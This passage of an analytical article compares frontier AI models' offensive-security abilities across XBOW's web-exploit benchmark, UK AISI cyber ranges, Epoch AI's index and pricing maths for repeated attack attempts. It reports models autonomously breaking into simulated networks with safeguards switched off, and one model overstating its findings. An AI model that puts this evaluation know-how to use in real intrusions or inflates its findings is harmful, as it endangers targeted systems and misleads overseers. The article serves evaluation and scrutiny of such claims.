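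Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos Preview was much better than the earlier tools, but he acknowledges that those tools had already found the easier bugs, so a scan that comes last is a poor way to compare them. The two projects also used the model differently. Mozilla's harness wrote and ran test cases, so it could discard any suspected bug it couldn't reproduce, while the curl scan only reread the code.

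When the model scanned curl, the code probably contained more flaws than the one it found. A few weeks later, in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg reported twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting the next release, a record for the project. The one from the Mythos Preview scan was due in the same release, so it was presumably among them. Stenberg doesn't say who or what found the others, but unless they were all very recent mistakes, most were probably in the code that the model had scanned.

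## Whether one costly model beats several cheaper attempts

Mozilla searched Firefox on many machines at once, and at that scale the price of each attempt matters. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $125 per million output tokens, which it writes. That is five times the price of an Opus model. OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5, so its output tokens cost about a quarter as much as Mythos Preview's.

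Tenable's experts used 40 billion tokens in a month, which would cost $1 million if all were billed at the input price. Providers usually charge much less, though, for text that an agent rereads.

Anthropic has since cut the price, to $10 and $50 for Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current version starts at $8 and $40, less than a third of the original price, and a faster mode costs twice that. Only vetted organisations can buy the model.

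SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI industry, argues that models should be compared by cost per task rather than price per token, and that Mythos makes up for much of its fivefold price by using fewer tokens. On ExploitBench, however, an attempt with Mythos Preview still cost about four times as much as one with GPT-5.5.

### What the same money buys

XBOW compared the models by estimated running cost, presumably using the announced price, since Mythos Preview wasn't on public sale. Ziegler concluded that the model "isn't terribly inefficient" for users who want high accuracy, but wasn't the best on XBOW's benchmarks. Another model given more time could be more accurate for less money. He saw the practical choice as running Mythos Preview briefly or GPT-5.5 for as long as necessary, and thought GPT-5.5 was often the better option.

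Ziegler's text gives no dollar figures, but XBOW published some in July, when it tested Grok 4.5. With a budget of about $1, apparently per case, Grok solved roughly 75% of the benchmark and its nearest rivals about 65%. With a few dollars, it approached 90%. GPT-5.5 eventually did slightly better, but at much higher cost. These sums matter because a pentest includes hundreds of such tasks. At $10 each, 300 tasks would cost $3,000, most of the $4,000 XBOW charges for its cheapest on-demand test.

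Grok used about as many tokens as GPT-5.5, so XBOW attributed most of Grok's advantage to xAI's lower prices. Price changes alone can therefore alter a ranking by cost. If Mythos Preview had sold for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, its output tokens would have cost only a third more than GPT-5.5's, and it might have come out ahead because it used fewer tokens.

### "A fixed token budget"

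SecurityWeek wrote that in XBOW's tests, with a "fixed token budget", Mythos Preview beats Opus 4.6 but loses to GPT-5.5. According to Ziegler, however, Mythos Preview leads token for token and loses its lead only when cost is taken into account.

SecurityWeek probably meant a fixed dollar budget, because its sentence follows Ziegler's remarks on running cost. The type of budget matters because a dollar buys 8,000 output tokens from Mythos Preview and about 33,000 from GPT-5.5. If Mythos Preview needed half as many tokens as GPT-5.5 to find a flaw, it would do better on a fixed token budget but worse on a fixed dollar budget. SecurityWeek may instead have taken its claim from one of XBOW's charts, but Ziegler's text is the better guide to XBOW's test.

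Epoch AI also writes of a "fixed budget", and the context there shows that it means money. It says the surge in flaws reported by Anthropic's partners doesn't show how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws for the same money, because the partners' spending probably surged too.

### Several tries for the price of one

Suppose the choir has $5 to test its download feature. A costly model would use the whole $5 on one attempt and find the flaw 80% of the time. A cheaper model costs $1 per attempt and finds it half the time. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

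1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt with the cheap model has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%, compared with 80% for the costly model. The cheap model would need only a 28% chance per attempt to match the costly model over five attempts.

The result depends on the cost of a whole attempt. If the costly model used half as many tokens as the cheap one, its attempt would cost $2.50, and the same money would buy only two cheap attempts. Together, those would succeed 75% of the time, so the costly model would do better.

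Repeated attempts with the cheap model can also cost less if the agent stops at the first success. With a limit of five attempts, it would need 1.9 on average where a flaw exists. But most places that a pentester checks have no flaw, and there the agent uses all five. If a site had 100 places to check and 5 had a flaw, checking them all would cost about $485 with the cheap model and $500 with the costly one. Every case in XBOW's benchmark has a flaw, so the average cost there would overstate the saving on a real site.

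Hacktron, which sells automated security scanning, reports that running smaller models repeatedly can find more flaws for the money in most applications. It benchmarked the models on two flaws it had found in one program, oauth2-proxy, which is thin evidence for such a broad claim. Hacktron also acknowledges that browsers and kernels may need a large model with an expert guiding it.

Costly models need repeated attempts too. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs of Mythos Preview in its search of the OpenBSD operating system. The run that found the most critical flaw cost less than $50, but in a passage quoted by the forum user johnfn, Anthropic warns that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". Nobody knew which run would succeed, so someone hoping to repeat the search should budget for the failures. (The thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings,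 which share the cost.)

### Point Estimate's comparison

Ziegler supports his conclusion about cost with Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?*, which uses tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The newsletter estimated that, on separate hacking exercises, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about two months ahead of the trend set by earlier models. It had few data points, and they were also consistent with no lead or a lead of several months.

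The institute also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

If both models used the same number of tokens per run, four runs with GPT-5.5 would cost no more than one with Mythos Preview. At a 20% success rate, four independent GPT-5.5 runs would succeed at least once 59% of the time, compared with 30% for one Mythos Preview run. Ten runs per model are too few to establish either rate, but the calculation shows why a slightly higher success rate may not justify a fourfold price. On a real network, though, every failed attack would give defenders another chance to notice.

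The comparison may also have understated Mythos Preview's ability. Epoch AI points out that some early tests used an older checkpoint, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, and that the version Anthropic released to its partners did better.

A test that limits tokens rather than spending can't show whether a costly model is worth its price. In its separate exercises, UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time, and it acknowledges that this limit understates what models can do. The same number of tokens costs four or five times as much with Mythos Preview as with GPT-5.5.

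### When the same cases keep failing

The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. But a model that fails because it lacks knowledge of how os.path.join treats a leading slash will probably fail on the fifth attempt for the same reason.

Suppose the cheap model always finds 40 of 100 flaws, never finds another 40, and finds each of the remaining 20 half the time. Its success rate on a single attempt is still 50%, but repeated attempts now help much less.

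| Cheap attempts per flaw | Cost per flaw | Found, if every flaw has a 50% chance | Found, if the same flaws keep failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | $2 | 75 | 55 |
| 3 | $3 | 88 | 58 |
| 5 | $5 | 97 | 59 |

The costly model finds 80 for $5 each, and no number of cheap attempts will get past 60.

XBOW's 2025 data suggest that real agents fall between these extremes. Its best agent at the time used what Ziegler called an alloy. At each step, the harness randomly chose either Sonnet 4.0 or Gemini 2.5 Pro to continue the same conversation, and each model treated the other's messages as its own. One such agent solved about 55% of the benchmark. If failures were independent, two agents together would have solved about 80%, but XBOW reports 68.8%. The second agent therefore solved roughly 31% of the cases that the first had missed, although the 55% and 68.8% figures may come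 from slightly different tests.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the same tendency in other work. When 30 copies of one model started building a game together, 18 gave their code branches the same name. If one copy makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too.

Using a different model for the second attempt helps. Two Sonnet agents solved 57.5% of XBOW's cases and two Gemini agents solved 46.4%. One of each solved 57.2%, almost as many as two Sonnets, although Gemini was weaker on its own. An alloy, which uses both models within a single attempt, did better because it could combine their ideas. Alloys of two Anthropic models performed only about as well as the average of the pair.

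Letting copies of a model coordinate their search can also help. Anthropic had 45 copies of Mythos Preview look for flaws in 15 open-source projects, using a shared forum to divide up the work. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Copies working separately, each assigned to particular parts of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The two sets had only 12 flaws in common. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the code assigned to the separate copies. Within that code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

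Anthropic also ran the group experiment with Opus 4.8, which found 41 flaws. Mythos Preview found 6.5 times as many. If both runs used the same number of tokens and Opus 4.8 cost a fifth as much per token, the Mythos Preview run cost five times as much. The more expensive model may therefore sometimes cost less per flaw, though XBOW didn't find this when testing websites. But another AI agent decided which of these findings were valid, which is weaker proof than a working exploit.

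### When no exploit can settle the answer

Repeated attempts help in XBOW's web test because a program can run each exploit and check whether it works, so four failures and one success still count as a success. Without such a check, someone has to decide which of the five answers to believe.

The formula applies to mistakes too. Suppose a model wrongly reports a flaw in 5% of attempts on a sound page. After five attempts per page, about 23% of sound pages would have at least one false report. A reliable validator rejects these at little cost, while a human reviewer has to work through them. Even if a validator wrongly accepted a finding in only 1% of attempts, nearly 5% of sound pages would have a false report after five attempts.

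A team can have several copies of a model vote on a judgement, such as whether a command is safe. If each copy were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority of three would be right about 90% of the time. But Mythos Preview's mistakes on XBOW's safety test came partly from reading rules too literally, and three copies given the same rule would probably make the same mistake. Rewriting the rule or using a different model should help more than voting. The much cheaper Haiku 4.5 scored higher on this test, though with prompts tuned for it.

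### Choosing models and the number of attempts

A security team first has to decide how much harm a missed flaw would do. XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models* argues that a cheap model that sometimes fails may suit attackers better than the best one, because they can run it against many targets and need only one real vulnerability. A bank testing its own website wants to find every flaw, so it has more reason to pay for a success rate a few percentage points higher.

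XBOW recommends Mythos when time is scarcer than money, and a cheaper model running for longer when money is scarcer. Running the cheaper attempts in parallel would save time, but a team would lose most of the money saved by stopping at the first success.

By July, XBOW advised teams doing web testing to consider GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, for the smallest budgets, Grok 4.5 for roughly $1 to $10, and GPT-5.5 for the highest solve rate at greater expense. A team could choose how many attempts to make by running a model repeatedly on flaws the team already knows about. If the third attempt finds almost nothing that the first two missed, the money for a fourth is better spent on a model from another company.

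More agents also need more coordination. Ciccone warns that they can test the same places repeatedly, which wastes money. XBOW relies on its coordinating program to limit this duplication.

XBOW keeps several models partly because different tasks within a single pentest suit different models. The best model for writing exploits isn't the best for validating them, and another is better at exploring the site. Commands have to be judged at every step, so a small, inexpensive model is attractive for that task. Keeping several models also lets XBOW change the mix when a provider cuts its prices.

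## Whether the findings can be trusted and whether other tests agree

XBOW can switch between providers, so it has little to gain from flattering one company's model, but it benefits if readers conclude that every model needs software like XBOW's. Its praise for Mythos Preview therefore deserves more trust than any finding that models need such software.

### Which findings suit XBOW

XBOW published some results that were unfavorable to Anthropic. Mythos Preview scored lowest of three Anthropic models at judging whether commands were safe, and Ziegler wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was often better value. But Anthropic had invited XBOW to test the model and supplied it. Ziegler opens by saying "today, we can finally share what we found", which suggests an agreement about when XBOW could publish. He doesn't say whether Anthropic read the text beforehand or could ask for changes.

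XBOW also relies on getting new models early. Ziegler described its early access to Opus 4.7 as exclusive, XBOW was in a select group that tried GPT-5.5 before release (XBOW, 2026), and it had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in advance. Early access lets the company adapt its product sooner, and it might not be invited again after a harsh review. This gives XBOW a reason to be polite to every provider, not just Anthropic.

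The posts do show some of this politeness. In April XBOW wrote that GPT-5.5 "seems rather comparable" to Mythos. Less than three weeks later Ziegler called Mythos Preview a significant step up over all existing models, "regardless of provider". GPT-5.5 was one of those models and was close behind on the same benchmark. Both statements are defensible, since the models were close per action and further apart per token, but they also gave each provider a favorable quote to use in advertising.

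XBOW also stands to gain from the unflattering results, so they are weaker evidence of impartiality than they look. If Mythos Preview reads rules too literally, overstates its findings and performs much worse without a live site, customers have reasons to buy the checks and live testing that XBOW sells. Ziegler draws this conclusion himself and ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration. The verdict on cost suits XBOW too, since three weeks later XBOW (2026) was telling customers that GPT-5.5's benchmark gains "translate directly into better autonomous security outcomes with XBOW".

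XBOW's praise for Mythos Preview's source code audits is the most believable, because XBOW has no obvious reason to exaggerate it. The company's main business is testing live sites by attacking them, and a customer who reads that the model is "extremely powerful" at auditing might decide to audit the code instead.

Other organisations have confirmed one of the convenient findings, that results depend heavily on the harness. The US defence contractor Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished, and that a cheap harness then closed the gap. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) divides such an attack into seven stages, from scanning the target to controlling its network, and concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". This supports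 Ziegler's remark about a brain needing a body, though the harness's low cost is less helpful to his employer.

No comparable outside test has examined XBOW's claim that live access matters more than source code. Tenable and Cloudflare both found that the model's leads needed checking, but neither measured how much worse the model did without access to the live site.

### What outsiders can't check

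XBOW keeps its web benchmark private, which helps keep the cases out of models' training data. But this means outsiders have to rely on XBOW's own account of the results, and even Epoch AI couldn't confirm anything beyond the published chart.

A private test can still disclose a good deal. BB Arena is a benchmark in which AI agents attack websites and programming interfaces without seeing the source code. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) keeps its exercises private too, but it states that there are 100 of them, each with four stages, and lists how many each model solved. A reader can see at once that the top score of 22 is no real improvement on the runner-up's 21. (BB Arena has something to sell as well, since it offers exercises for training AI models.)

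Press coverage that repeats XBOW's findings isn't further evidence for them. ThreatCluster's *XBOW Evaluates Anthropic's Mythos Preview for Offensive Security* lists a version of the evaluation under the name of BleepingComputer, a security news site. ThreatCluster's summary doesn't identify the article as sponsored, so it's unclear from the summary whether XBOW paid for it. Either way, the summary describes XBOW's own tests, so the article doesn't add a second set of measurements.

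### How Anthropic used the results

In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic called XBOW "an independent security platform" and accurately quoted two phrases from the company's evaluation. It also kept XBOW's limits on each claim, saying that "significant step up over all existing models" applied to XBOW's web exploit benchmark and "absolutely unprecedented precision" to a token-for-token comparison.

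The update doesn't mention that Anthropic had invited XBOW to do the testing. It also leaves out how close GPT-5.5 came, which matters more because GPT-5.5 was on general sale and Mythos Preview was not. A security manager reading the update would reasonably assume that nothing comparable was available to buy.

Anthropic listed XBOW's result beside four other sources of support, which aren't all equally independent. Two were ExploitBench and ExploitGym, benchmarks on which Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Further down the same page, Anthropic says it supported the development of both. David Brumley, a co-author of ExploitBench, described it as the first independent benchmark of its kind, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. Anthropic's support doesn't mean it influenced the scores, and ExploitBench leaves little room for favouritism because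 software checks each step. But a company is more likely to support benchmarks in skills where it expects its models to do well.

The third source, Mozilla, used the model and had a large stake in the fixes. The fourth, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has no security product to sell. Its results deserve the most weight, although it too depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models.

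### Two models under one name

Outsiders tested at least two versions of Mythos Preview. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and later checkpoints can be considerably more capable. Epoch AI distinguishes an "early" version, about as capable as GPT-5.5, from the much stronger "April" version that Project Glasswing's participants received on 7 April.

Ziegler doesn't say which version XBOW used, and his dates fit either. Anthropic invited XBOW around mid-March, three weeks before the April version went to partners. But Ziegler also said on 12 May that XBOW had received the model "a few weeks back", which could mean mid-April. XBOW may have started with one version and finished with the other.

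Which version XBOW tested affects how to interpret the near tie with GPT-5.5 in the web test. If XBOW had the early version, Epoch AI's account would predict a near tie, and the evaluation understates the abilities of the model that Glasswing's partners used. If XBOW had the April version, then even the stronger model was only slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 at attacking websites. XBOW could resolve this by publishing the checkpoint's name or the dates of its runs.

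Other writers have drawn firm conclusions from the early version. The day after XBOW's evaluation appeared, the security expert Schneier (2026) cited AISI's evaluations of the two models in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* went further, saying the results suggested Anthropic could have skipped its restricted release. Both relied on AISI's first round of tests, which came before its report on a newer checkpoint. Point Estimate's analysis, which Ziegler used as outside support for his remarks on cost, probably relied on the same round.

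### What the UK institute measured

AISI's simplest tests are capture-the-flag exercises, like those in XBOW's first benchmark. The Decoder describes a set of 95 at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as reverse engineering, breaking encryption and exploiting memory errors. At the hardest level, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 68.6% and Opus 4.7 in 48.6%.

The 2.8-point gap between the leaders is within the margin of error. It is also smaller than the change in Mythos Preview's score between AISI's reports. In April, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* put the model's success rate at 73%, which would have placed it ahead.

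AISI also runs "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to take over from within. One, called The Last Ones, has about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts without a password and must find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. AISI counts 32 steps in the attack and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Models could use up to 100 million tokens per run.

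The early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint had finished in 6 of 10 runs. This checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before.

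| AISI test | Mythos Preview, early version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert exercises | 73%, later given as 68.6% | – | 71.4% |
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 runs | 6 of 10 runs | 2 of 10 runs, later given as 3 |
| Cooling Tower | None | 3 of 10 runs | None |

AISI doesn't explain why GPT-5.5's score on The Last Ones changed from 2 to 3. Axios and The Decoder both give the original figure as 2, so AISI may have repeated the runs.

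With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and with 6 in 10, from about 26% to 88%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which strengthens the case for a real improvement. Epoch AI, which had more benchmarks to draw on, agrees that the newer version was much better.

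AISI has also tried to compare the models by the length of task they can handle. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and has timed people on over a third of the tasks. It then works out the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. This was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length models could handle at that success rate had been doubling every 4.7 months.

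Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both went well beyond that trend, but AISI's exercises, like XBOW's test with source code, had become too easy to rank the best models. The longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed its token limit.

These results support XBOW's findings on the size of the advance over Opus 4.6. They also support its findings on GPT-5.5, at least for the early version, which was level with Mythos Preview on the exercises and nearly level on the network. But an agent in XBOW's test has to exploit one flaw in a website, while an agent in The Last Ones has to link dozens of steps across a network. A model could be much better at keeping track of a long attack without being any better at finding a flaw in a website's code.

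Neither XBOW nor UK AISI tested Mythos Preview against active defenders. In UK AISI's test networks, the model also faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI still acknowledged these gaps in July. They matter less for a penetration test than for a criminal attack.

### Seven months ahead of the trend

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. No single test suits every model, because weak models fail everything on a hard test and strong ones solve everything on an easy one, but the tests overlap enough to place all the models on one scale. Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025 and measured how far each new model lay above it.

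The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of this trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. Mythos Preview's estimate is higher, but the intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months, so the size of its lead over GPT-5.5 is quite uncertain.

XBOW's web test is one of the fifteen in the index, so the index isn't a fully independent check on XBOW. This matters little because much of Mythos Preview's gain came from four other sources: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's networks, and a test in which models steal from simulated blockchain contracts. Anthropic created the blockchain test and supported ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so only AISI's networks have no such connection to the company. These connections aren't a reason to discard the index.

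The index mostly measures how well models develop exploits. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in that skill and much better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI was less sure about the model's advance in finding vulnerabilities.

The evidence on discovery looks just as strong at first. Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations and found that the total was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than ten thousand high-severity or critical flaws in a month, and several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before.

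But spending on the search had probably surged too, helped by Anthropic's credits and a programme from OpenAI. If a company used to spend $1,000 to find 10 flaws and now spends $4,000 to find 36, it finds far more flaws, but each one costs about $111 instead of $100. Counting only the flaws would credit the new model with an improvement that the extra money could entirely explain. To separate the effect of the model from that of the money, someone would have to run an older model on the same code with the same budget.

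Some evidence suggests that older or smaller models would have done well. Epoch AI cites the startup AISLE, which says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. This is only partial evidence, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. Epoch AI also points to curl, where Mythos Preview had only one vulnerability to report because earlier AI tools had already found others. However, subtle bugs survived for years in other heavily tested software, which is evidence to the contrary.

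Epoch AI suspects that the model's practical advantage in discovery is that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. XBOW's Ziegler also found Mythos Preview better than many predecessors at rejecting false findings. But he complained that it overstates the importance of what it finds, which seems to conflict with Epoch AI's view that it judges severity better. Both can be true if earlier models overstated importance even more, but neither XBOW nor Epoch AI publishes the comparison that would show this.

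The false positive rate also varies a lot with the setting. Cloudflare's team thought the model's rate was better than that of human testers, while Axios reported a rate of about 30% for Palo Alto Networks, which used several models. No single rate applies to every setting, because teams scan different code and do different amounts of checking before they count a finding.

### Finding and exploiting in one score

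Epoch AI's distinction shows what XBOW's web score can't reveal, because a pass requires both skills. If f is the share of flaws that it finds, and e is the share of those that it manages to exploit, then its pass rate is

f × e

XBOW's scores don't show whether Mythos Preview outperformed Opus 4.6 by finding more flaws or by writing better exploits. The pass rates estimated earlier were 82% for Opus 4.6 and 89.6% for Mythos Preview. If both models found 95% of the flaws, then Opus 4.6 exploited about 86% of the flaws it found and Mythos Preview about 94%, so the whole gain came from writing better exploits. The scores would be the same if both models exploited 95% of the flaws they found, but Opus 4.6 found about 86% of all the flaws and Mythos Preview about 94%. In that case, the whole gain came from discovery.

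The two skills are harder to separate in practice, because an agent often finds a flaw by trying to exploit it. An odd reply from the choir's server may be the agent's first sign that the download page is vulnerable. Even so, XBOW could partly separate them by reading the records of failed runs and counting how many times the agent named the right flaw.

XBOW's headline result, a large cut in missed flaws, doesn't contradict Epoch AI's doubts about discovery, because a model that had improved mainly at exploitation would be expected to show the same cut. XBOW bases its opinion that the model stands out more for reading code than for proving exploits on other evidence, such as its testers' experience and the runs without a live site. XBOW is also comparing the model's skills with each other, while Epoch AI compares the model with its predecessors.

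The kind of software tested may explain why Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was large in ExploitBench but small on websites. An attack on a browser has many stages, and a model that is better at exploits can do better at each one. On a website, one well-made request is often enough, such as one with a leading slash that opens a private folder. Once both models have found that request, a test can measure little further difference in their skill.

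*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* defends the model on different grounds. It argues that the tests on which the two models tied measure general hacking or work with known bugs, whereas Anthropic's claim was about finding and exploiting new ones. It offers XBOW's benchmark and ExploitBench as tests of that skill. The objection to the other tests is fair, but ExploitBench gives the model both the bug and its fix, so it does not measure discovery. XBOW's benchmark does require discovery, though only of bugs that were already known.

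### The newer models

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic described the model as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at security tasks, and Epoch AI expected its own conclusions about Mythos Preview to hold for the new model.

CyScenarioBench allows a rough comparison with later models from OpenAI. The security company Irregular developed it to test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, including planning and recovering from mistakes. Epoch AI took the figures for Anthropic's models from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5, and Irregular published the figures for OpenAI's models.

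| Model | Success rate on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

Before GPT-6 Astra existed, Irregular told Epoch AI that scores from different companies were comparable. If that still holds, Astra succeeds twice as often as Mythos Preview. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had abilities rated "critical" under OpenAI's own safety framework.

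On 1 December AISI published results for Zero Energy, a much harder network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route for an attacker. It has stronger login controls, a separate computer for administrators and software that monitors each machine for attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the models were given only one goal, to recover a scrambled form of the research network's administrator password, and had to work out the rest.

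Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes out of twelve is much firmer evidence than three out of ten, since a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time.

The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. It used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million that AISI had allowed Mythos Preview on the easier network. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

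The models had some help. A misconfigured router let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one of Windows' main protections for passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Monitoring software was running, but there was no security team to respond to it. Help Net Security quotes a list of other ways the simulation differed from a real company, including that it had no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten equipment.

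These results cover only OpenAI's models, so no direct comparison with Mythos Preview or its successors is possible. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as Mythos Preview on CyScenarioBench and failed every run on Zero Energy, so Mythos Preview would probably have failed Zero Energy too. That is a guess based on a different benchmark, and Mythos 5.2 might do much better.

XBOW's own benchmark is poorly suited to measuring differences between strong models. Grok 4.5 scored about 93% on it in July, so a better model could find at most about 7 more flaws in every 100. XBOW's *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) covers Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Opus 4.7, GLM-5.2 and Muse Spark 1.1. XBOW's *AI Evaluation* lists a later post on Grok 4.7, but no separate post on Mythos 5, Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

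XBOW's interest has also moved from the best models to the cheapest adequate ones. Ziegler told CyberScoop in August that cheaper models could now outperform the leading ones if given more time, whereas six months earlier an open model would have gone off track during a long task. XBOW later subtitled its autumn comparison of models "Why Cost Changes Everything".

Models have more room to improve on BB Arena's website exercises. By late November, the top-scoring model, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22 of the 100 exercises, and GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 12. An agent earns credit only if it completes all four stages of an attack, so the low scores don't mean these models would do badly on XBOW's cases. The Anthropic models listed by BB Arena don't include any version of Mythos. Testing Mythos Preview on BB Arena would provide the outside check that XBOW's web result still lacks.
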